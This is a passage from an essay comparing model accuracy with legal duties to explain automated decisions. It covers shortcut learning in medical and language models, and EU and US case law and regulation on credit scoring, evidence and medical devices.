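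This is good evidence for London's side. Outsiders found the fault by testing, and Epic seems to have largely corrected it without making the model more readable. The new version still needs local checks, because catching 60% of cases required an alert score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients at the four sites had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

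### Models that score alike and behave differently

In Zech's experiment, the shortcut raised the test score, so training favoured it. D'Amour and colleagues found that models can also differ in which shortcuts they use, with almost no effect on the score. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Underspecification is closely related to predictive multiplicity, but they focused on how such models behave on cases unlike those in the ordinary test.

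In one experiment, researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The researchers then made 20 models from each copy, adapting them to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time.

Next they tested the models on sentences whose grammar and meaning contradict a stereotype. In "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", for example, "she" must be the mechanic, but a model that associates mechanics with men may choose the customer. The researchers measured how closely each model's treatment of men and women followed the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy, so choosing the most accurate of the 100 models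 would not have been a way to avoid the stereotype.

They saw hints of the same thing in medicine. Ten models for recognising skin conditions came from the same procedure, but their accuracy varied more from one model to the next on some skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain most of this variation, but probably not the variation on one type of fairly dark skin.

D'Amour and colleagues found these differences with what they call stress tests. A tester can report results by group, use data from a different source, or change one detail of a case and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. None of these tests requires looking inside the model. Their results also suggest that avoiding a shortcut need not reduce accuracy. But stress test results apply only to the model tested. If the bank retrains its model with a new seed, it has to run the tests again, even if the overall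 accuracy stays the same.

Stress tests have also exposed shortcuts in much larger models that take both text and images. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on medical benchmarks. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the image. In some cases, a doctor may also have been able to answer from the text alone. But right answers that don't depend on the scan aren't evidence that a model can read scans, even if they add up to a high score. Newer models have since replaced these six, and the result is at least as much a criticism of the benchmarks as of the models.

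### What wider testing can and cannot find

Testing elsewhere works well against shortcuts that exist only in some places, such as a hospital's metal tokens, but fails when the shortcut exists everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which doctors often treat by inserting a tube in the chest. Many X-rays with this label therefore show a tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Such a model "may even generalize well", they write, because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes. But it could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and doesn't have a tube yet.

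A tester can check whether the model relies on the tubes by scoring the images without tubes separately, but it is hard to think of doing so. A heat map that highlights the tube, or a readable model with a suspicious rule, can suggest what to test next. Inspecting a model and testing it are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests, because inspection raises suspicions that a well-chosen test can often confirm.

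Neither a model's test score nor its formula will reliably reveal a mistake in the labels. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts the Sepsis-3 time perfectly could still be too late to help, but no score against that label would show it, and the model's formula would not look odd. To find the problem, someone has to compare the label with what doctors need to know.

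Asthma is the hardest kind of case for testing, because the outcomes in the records depend on the treatment that the model will help to allocate. Lending has the same problem. Suppose a bank used to give every borrower with a past bankruptcy a personal adviser, and the advisers kept defaults low. A model trained on the bank's records would score bankruptcy in a borrower's favor and pass its test. If the bank then dismissed the advisers, many of these borrowers would default. If the model were a points table, anyone in the lending department could see the extra points for bankruptcy and ask why they were there.

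The bank also can't easily test for shortcuts that count against people, because it has no repayment records for applicants it refused. If its model marks applicants down for having a personal loan but no credit card, as the one in Asia did, the bank will probably find out only by examining the model, or by changing that detail in an applicant's file and running the model again.

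## Laws that require reasons for an individual decision

The woman the bank refused cannot run its model, so she depends on what others are required to tell her. Several laws require a lender or a credit agency to tell her something about the decision in her case. They differ over who must explain, when, and in how much detail, but for each law we can ask whether the bank would comply by telling her that its model is 90% accurate.

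### The argument over the GDPR

In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

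High accuracy is not one of the three exceptions. Recital 71 of the GDPR encourages organisations to minimise errors, but as one safeguard among several. The recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but creates no duties by itself, also says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. Lawyers argued for years about whether the binding articles require one.

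In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. Only a non-binding recital mentions explaining a decision, and a proposal to put such a right in the binding text had failed. The articles also use the same wording for information that an organisation must give when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so the wording could hardly refer to the reasons for a particular decision.

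Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, and that she can't contest a decision without some idea of what led to it.

On the narrow reading, the bank could have sent every applicant the same leaflet describing the kind of data the model uses, what it predicts and what happens to people with high scores. The leaflet would have given the woman more information than the bank's 90% figure, which doesn't cover the model's logic, but nothing about her own refusal.

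### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman the judgment calls CK, which would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

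CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court and claimed that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this explanation was not enough for her to understand how the score had come about.

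That ruling became final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that the agency used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
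- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

According to the information the agency gave CK, including a score, her credit standing was very good. Yet the operator had refused her a contract for 10 euros a month because of her profile. Perhaps it had received a different score from the one she saw. If so, "equal weighting", even if true, described a calculation that had not led to the refusal. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much information CK could demand and, with good reason, whether she had to be able to verify it.

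### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The Court essentially agreed with Selbst and Powles, and it used much the same argument as they had, that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it.

The explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it covers the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The agency therefore also had to explain why the real profile differed from the result it had shown CK.

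Some after-the-fact explanations may not meet this requirement. Simple rules of the kind Vredenburgh suggests, which match the model's decisions for most applicants, can't be what the bank applied to the rest. Even where the decisions match, the rules might rely on different grounds, as ProPublica's formula may have done with COMPAS. The wording favours a bank that can show its explanation came from the model itself, though the Court did not discuss after-the-fact explanations, and one could argue that a close approximation is good enough.

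The Court also held that a company does not comply by merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A printout of a suspect's path through all 509 of HART's decision trees would presumably fail for this reason. The expert's list for CK might also fail if the agency sent it without any guidance.

The Court said in paragraph 61 that the complexity of the operations cannot relieve a company of its duty to explain. A developer therefore cannot argue that the only choice is between an unreadable printout and nothing. The company must describe the operations so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The rule is strict, but the standard is fairly modest, since a list of inputs would go some way towards meeting it.

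Under paragraph 62, the national court "could" accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficiently clear. Such an explanation would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank could comply in this way even if nobody can follow its model's calculation.

A counterfactual is an odd example of describing a procedure, however, because it describes what the model would have done with a different file rather than how it handled this one. The Court left it to the judges in Vienna to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough. Paragraph 62 also does not require the factor to be a good reason for refusing anyone. If the agency told CK that she would have got her contract with an address in another district, the explanation would be faithful, but it would probably give her a new reason to complain.

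The bank's 90% accuracy figure does not meet even the easiest part of this test, because it does not identify any of the woman's data and would be the same if the bank had approved her.

### Secrets go to the judge

Under the Court's ruling, CK may not be able to check everything herself. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court has to weigh the interests case by case.

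The agency could no longer refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret, but CK might still have to trust a judge who had seen the formula without seeing it herself. Having a judge review the formula is a reasonable answer to secrecy, the first of Burrell's three kinds of opacity, but it helps much less if the judge can't understand the model either.

Some lower courts have been more specific. In April 2025, the Regional Court in Bayreuth held that a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, in what way and with what weight (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). General information about the basis of the calculation was not enough, and trade secrecy did not excuse the agency from explaining. The court ordered the agency to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it.

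A statement of reasons that lists whether leaving out each factor would have changed the decision can mislead. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has either a low income or a short time in their job, and an applicant has both. Leaving out one factor would not change the decision, because the bank would still refuse her for the other. Each line of the statement would be true, but she would wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered.

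### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator refused CK, but the credit agency had to explain because of an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, of December 2023. In that case, a bank had refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise the person could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would know how it had calculated the score but not have to explain it, while the bank would have to explain a calculation it did not know.

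But a refused customer may struggle to show that the bank drew strongly on the score, because she doesn't know how the bank decides. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with this problem on 21 October 2026, in four cases that began with requests to SCHUFA in 2023. The appeal court in Dresden had sided with the four claimants and, according to *BGH* (2026), ordered SCHUFA to tell them, among other things, the weights of the criteria that most influenced their scores and how informative the scores were.

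The Federal Court overturned those orders. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the Dresden court should first have examined whether the score was decisive for someone's choice to enter into or end a contract with the claimant. Claimants have to prove that it was, but the Federal Court made this much easier. They only have to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive, though SCHUFA can try to rebut the presumption (*Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, 2026).

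SCHUFA welcomed the judgments, which Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) calls a partial success for the company. But the Federal Court also said that the letters SCHUFA had sent the claimants in 2023 were inadequate if the claimants are entitled to an explanation. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), the letters gave tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities that the claimants would meet their obligations, and referred them to the internet for the rest.

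This comes closer than any other judgment here to ruling on the bank's reply. Each claimant had received an individual probability, which is more personal than an overall accuracy figure. Even if that probability had been perfectly calibrated, they could have learned from it only how likely they were to pay, not how SCHUFA had arrived at it. The Dresden court also has yet to decide how much detail SCHUFA must give them, according to *SCHUFA-Urteil*, a report on the technology site ifun.

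The drawback of the Federal Court's approach is that people can demand an explanation only after something bad has happened. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to know what to improve has no claim under this part of the GDPR. Kate Vredenburgh would object, because she thinks helping people plan ahead is half the purpose of explanations. A similar argument has come up in Austria, where a company complained to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the highest administrative court, that it was being asked for information although it might only "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The court annulled the lower ruling.

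Germany will have a different rule from 20 November 2026, when an amendment to its data protection act comes into force. The amendment obliges SCHUFA to explain its methods transparently, and Reuters reports that this duty applies even if no loan or tenancy has been refused. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, supported the aim of legal certainty but thought a draft of the new rule would not achieve it. It objected in particular to a blanket ban on using address data. It is unclear whether such a ban would cover how long someone has lived at an address, which is worth up to 94 points in SCHUFA's new score.

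### The price of leaving people out

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty so far in this area. The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

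The authority found that Uber had violated the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human took part in them.

Uber has appealed, so a court could still reduce or annul the fine. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. The European Data Protection Board says Uber has stopped the violations.

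In their summaries, the two authorities do not discuss how many of the suspected drivers had actually committed fraud. A high proportion would not have helped Uber much under Article 22. Software that is right about 99 drivers in 100 still makes an automated decision about each of them, and under the regulation that decision's legality depends on whether one of the three exceptions applies and whether the driver could get a human to review his case.

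The same rule may tempt companies to avoid giving explanations by involving an employee in each decision. If the employee takes a real part, the decision is no longer "solely" automated, and the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) may no longer apply. The SCHUFA judgment limits this option, because an employee who nearly always follows the score is drawing strongly on it. But a bank whose staff sometimes overrule its own model could argue that it owes the refused woman nothing under these articles.

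### The AI Act: an accuracy figure for the bank, an explanation for the customer

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains both of the things that this dispute is about. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare its level of accuracy, and how the provider measured it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 says what else the instructions must contain, including information that helps the system's users to interpret its output. (Frohnapfel and colleagues read the Act as also requiring performance figures for individuals, on a debatable reading.)

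These two articles require the company that built the system to state the model's accuracy to the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. The statement helps a bank decide whether to buy a credit model, but it isn't meant for applicants who are refused credit.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a bank couldn't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

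Article 86 applies only to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. Someone refused a loan by a model can therefore invoke it. Most medical AI counts as high-risk for another reason, because the law already regulates it as a medical device, and Article 86 excludes those systems. A patient whose scan a model flags therefore usually can't invoke it. The article also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

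It is unclear how much detail the words "role" and "main elements" require. A bank might say that the model estimated the applicant's risk at 42%, that its limit is 30%, and that the loan officer saw no reason to depart from the result. This accurately describes the system's role, but it may leave out main elements of the decision if the inputs behind the 42% count as elements. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment suggests that they should, although it interprets a different law.

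Because the high-risk duties were postponed, the provider of a credit-scoring model does not have to declare its accuracy under Article 15 until 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. It is less clear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, starts to apply. The Commission's proposal for the delay named three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so one could argue that it has applied since August 2026. A bank could answer that Article 86 covers only decisions involving high-risk systems, and that the rule defining those systems was also postponed. The bank's argument seems stronger, but it would have the strange result that the right was formally in force for sixteen months without covering any system.

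### Consumer credit from November 2026

For ordinary loans in the EU, the new Consumer Credit Directive is more specific and will apply sooner, from 20 November 2026, through each member state's implementing laws. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 lets the consumer ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

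The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. If the lender refuses the application, it must also tell the applicant without delay that it assessed her automatically and how she can contest the result.

Giving the 90% figure would not meet this requirement either, although it is arguably relevant to one part. If the lender has to explain the risks of the processing, those risks surely include the chance of a mistake, and the woman might learn that half of the refused applicants would have repaid. That is hardly a reason for refusing her, but it would help her decide whether to ask for a review.

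The directive improves on the GDPR in two ways. The assessment only has to *involve* automated processing, so there's no dispute about how much a loan officer contributed. And the duty falls on the lender, whom the woman already knows, so she does not have to prove that a score from somewhere else was decisive. Still, a lender that buys its scores can only explain what the agency tells it. The German consumer federation vzbv takes the opposite approach in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* and demands that credit agencies be the main contact for people with problems about their scores. It also wants agencies to tell consumers when a company reports a missed payment, because such a report usually lowers the score and the person may otherwise learn of it only from a refusal.

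### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a statement of the principal reasons.

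Under Regulation B, a lender cannot meet the requirement to give reasons by telling an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The bank's reply, "Our model is 90% accurate," is less informative than either statement because it doesn't even tell her that she scored badly.

The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender really considered. More than four are unlikely to help the applicant. For points tables, it describes two acceptable ways of choosing them. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose the woman has 55 points and needs 80:

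| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Payment record | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The first method identifies her payment record as her main problem, because she is 20 points short there. The second identifies her income, where she is 25 points short. Both letters would be lawful. The choice of baseline that affected SHAP's results is therefore an old problem in lending, and the law has long allowed either baseline.

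Each factor in a table has a definite number of points, but if a model's inputs interact, the lender first needs a method such as SHAP to divide the score among them. The commentary was written for simpler systems and does not say how faithful that division must be.

The commentary also shows what sort of reason the law wants. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. It has to disclose the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and the example given is the age of a car. The rule requires a causal explanation, or part of one, and hardly asks for a justification. The lender in Asia would have complied by writing "no credit card", however puzzling its customers found that. (Other parts of the same act forbid some reasons altogether, such as race, sex or religion.)

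A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the refusal relied on a credit report. The lender must then name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any score it used, along with the main factors that lowered that score.

### What the regulator withdrew

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules against many lenders, issued Circular 2022-03 on complex algorithms. The bureau said that a lender could not excuse noncompliance by calling its technology "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new" (quoted in CU Times, *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning*, 2022). In a footnote, it warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model, so lenders have to validate them, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

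A second circular, from September 2023, concerned the bureau's own sample forms. Lenders sometimes tick the closest reason on the form, and the bureau objected to this if the box didn't reflect the actual reason. The CFPB (2023) noted that complex models may use data from consumer surveillance, some of which "may not intuitively relate to" the chance that someone will repay. Skadden (2024), a law firm, thought the bureau was asking for more than lenders were used to. The sample form's reasons include a payment history that "was not satisfactory", and none is as specific as "the location of the business", one of the bureau's examples.

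The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and Regulation B, which the circular interpreted, still require specific and accurate reasons and make no exception for models that are hard to understand. When the circular came out, a lawyer for the credit unions' national association told CU Times that it contained no new interpretation of Regulation B. If she was right, the withdrawal did not remove any new interpretation.

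A lender may reasonably expect less enforcement from a regulator that has withdrawn its warning. Applicants can sue under the act themselves, but those who receive a plausible letter that names the wrong factor will seldom learn that they have grounds to sue.

### Scores that teachers could not verify

Credit law applies to private lenders because Congress chose to regulate them. Public bodies in the United States must also respect the constitutional guarantee of due process. A group of teachers relied on that guarantee to challenge a scoring system in Houston.

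The city's school district rated teachers partly with software called EVAAS, which estimated a teacher's effect on her pupils' test results. SAS, the company that owned the software, kept its workings secret, even from the district. Teachers whose scores were too low could lose their jobs, and their union sued. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, ruled on the district's motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case in its favour without a trial.

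The teachers first argued that the scores measured teaching so poorly that using them was irrational. He rejected this because the constitution lets a public body use a fairly imprecise tool as long as it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. Houston's system passed this test, though a more accurate one would have passed more easily.

The teachers' second argument was that they couldn't check whether their own scores were right, and the judge thought this was enough of a case to go to trial. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and a teacher without access to the formula and data had no meaningful way to find the error. The district admitted that it couldn't correct one teacher's score without rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's, so it did not correct scores once the company had calculated them.

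Smith did not order SAS to reveal its method. He wrote that if a public body makes such decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

This was one trial judge's ruling on which claims should go to trial, so other courts need not follow it. It also does not help the woman who was refused, because her bank is private. But it shows that a court can treat accuracy and the chance to correct a mistake as separate requirements. Evidence about the average quality of the scores was relevant to the first claim but not the second.

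### Colorado and California

Some American states have tried to extend the duty to give reasons beyond credit. An act Colorado passed in May 2024 covered loans as well as decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance and health care. An organisation that made an adverse decision with substantial help from a high-risk AI system would have to state the principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed. The person would be able to correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses fought the act, and the legislature postponed it in 2025 before any of these duties took effect.

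California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions. A consumer can ask for the system's logic, in enough detail to understand how it processed her data to produce its output about her. This right is closer to the European one than to the US federal one, because it covers the process rather than a short list of reasons. However, the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial law, so an applicant for an ordinary bank loan may get little from the rules.

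Citing the 90% figure would not satisfy either law. But an organisation that keeps a person sufficiently involved in its decisions may fall outside California's rules and Article 22 of the GDPR.

### A model that its own developer cannot explain

None of these laws forbids opaque models, but they require the company to explain its decision. If its engineers can't say why the model refused the woman, the company is breaking the law in the EU, where complexity is no excuse, and probably in the United States too. It can avoid this by using a readable model. More often, it will compute an explanation afterwards, which may not satisfy the law.

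"Actually applied" and "accurately describe" both seem to require a faithful explanation, but no court or regulator has set a test for faithfulness. It is unclear whether a bank would comply if its SHAP values changed with the baseline, or if two methods named different inputs. Regulation B accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a points table, which suggests some leniency, though the European wording suggests less. A tested counterfactual is the safest option under present law, because it is true of the model the bank used and the Court of Justice has mentioned counterfactuals with approval. However, the bank can choose which of several hundred true counterfactuals to send.

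The procedures for checking an explanation also depend on someone understanding the model once they have seen it. In Vienna, the judges needed an expert to say what a credit agency would have to disclose about even an ordinary score. A judge who received all 4.2 million of HART's decision points in confidence would understand the model no better than the police officers who use it. She could appoint an expert to run altered files through the model and compare the results with the company's explanation. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment would allow this but does not require it, and it would be expensive in a dispute over 10 euros a month. Houston's solution, to stop using scores that nobody can verify, is cheaper, but a private company would have to be ordered to adopt it.

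A faithful explanation may also be of little use to the person. Suppose the bank finds that it refused the woman because of a combination of thirty inputs, none of which would have changed the result by itself. It could name the four largest contributions, but she might improve all four and still not get the loan. It could describe the whole combination, but then the letter would be neither concise nor intelligible. These laws assume that each decision has a reason short enough to put in a letter, which was generally true of decisions made with the loan officers and points tables that lawmakers had in mind.

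## When law accepts statistical reliability in place of reasons

Law does not always require reasons. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog signalled that it smelled drugs at the door of a truck, and the driver argued that this did not justify searching the truck. Florida's highest court had required records of how often the dog had been right in the field, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. If a dog has done well in a genuine training or certification programme, a court can normally presume that its alert justifies a search, although the driver may dispute the quality of the programme or the handler's conduct.

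The dog could not explain its reasons. But a search requires much weaker evidence than a conviction, and its result soon shows whether the decision to search was right, unlike when a loan is refused.

### A known error rate

American courts apply a similar idea to expert testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said that judges deciding whether a jury may hear scientific testimony should consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. None of these factors requires an account of how the method reached its result in the case at hand.

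Fingerprint comparison shows how a method can satisfy this test. Examiners decide largely by trained judgement whether two prints came from the same finger. In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues ran a black-box study, which recorded only the examiners' answers, and gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. An examiner who can't fully explain her judgement can still cite error rates like these.

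The error rate gets the method into court, but Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, also requires the expert to apply the method reliably to the facts of the case. If the print is badly smudged and the study used clear ones, the 0.1% error rate may not apply to it.

Even an error rate that applies to the case is easy to misread. Suppose police compare a robber's photograph with a million driving-licence photographs, using software that wrongly matches one person in 100,000. They should expect about ten false matches, even if the robber isn't in the collection. It would be true to tell a jury that the software is right about 99.999% of innocent people, but it would badly mislead them about any one of those ten.

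### Machine evidence without an expert

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but the law is less clear when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, worries about a witness who merely "pressed the button" on facial recognition software and has no idea how it works. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

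The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. Under the rule, AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to meet the same reliability standards as a human expert's testimony. Some commenters, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the problem was already urgent, while others saw no problem yet. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that critics feared the rule would cover ordinary surveillance footage and that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department opposed the rule in a 13-page letter.

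In May 2026 the committee revised its draft rule. A party would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could rely on other proof. According to the accompanying draft note, if nobody can explain an opaque model's process, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

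The draft would accept statistical reliability in place of an explanation, but on conditions that the bank's 90% figure does not meet. Judges would ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it.

It is less clear how often this exception would apply. The committee attributes the difficulty to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself", which is an odd description of ordinary training. A neural network can be impossible to explain without having that ability. If judges apply the passage to every model that is opaque because of its scale, the exception will cover most machine learning cases.

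The rule is not in force and may never be. In May the committee decided not to seek comments on the revised version yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. On 15 October the committee heard from invited experts, who had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

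### What the regulator asks of a medical device

London wanted regulators to license a medical model for a specific task, as they do with drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did something close to this in 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. Staff get an instruction either to refer the patient to a specialist or to repeat the test in a year, with no reasons given.

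The company tested the system on patients at ten primary care sites, with targets for its error rates fixed in advance. Of the 819 patients whose results the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had retinopathy serious enough to refer.

| | Needed referral | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System referred | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| System did not refer | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

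The system found 87.4% of the patients who needed referral and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others, against minimum targets of 85% and 82.5%. Its overall accuracy was 89%, slightly below that of the bank's model, but the evidence is much better because the figures come from the clinics and the kind of patient the company intended it for, and they separate missed disease from false alarms.

Many AI devices reach the market on less evidence than this. A company can often get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and it may be able to show this with stored images. The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), marked as not for implementation, recommends testing on data kept separate from the training data and reporting results for relevant patient groups.

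Reasons matter more in determining which software the FDA regulates. Under a 2016 statute, software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images fails another criterion, so it remains a device even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. But developers of software that works on ordinary medical records can, in effect, choose either to let clinicians check the basis of each recommendation or to submit to regulation as a device and show the FDA that the software performs well enough.

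However, the "basis" may consist largely of test results. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends giving clinicians a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the studies that validated it. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data, and adds that seeing how the logic applied to that patient helps clinicians. The guidance isn't binding, and it lists machine learning among the acceptable general approaches. A developer of an opaque model might therefore argue that a thorough account of its testing is enough. That argument would fit poorly with the statute's wording, since a doctor who knows only that software is usually right can do little except rely on it.

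The FDA does not think software can meet the criterion in urgent decisions, because clinicians have no time for a review and are more likely to over-rely on the software. One of the agency's examples is a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if it meets the other criteria, but would enforce them if the program predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance still does not make clear which decisions are "time critical".

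The statute gives the clinician this opportunity for review, so a patient who wants to know why the software recommended something has to rely on her doctor, who may not be able to tell her.

### Two courts on risk scores for offenders

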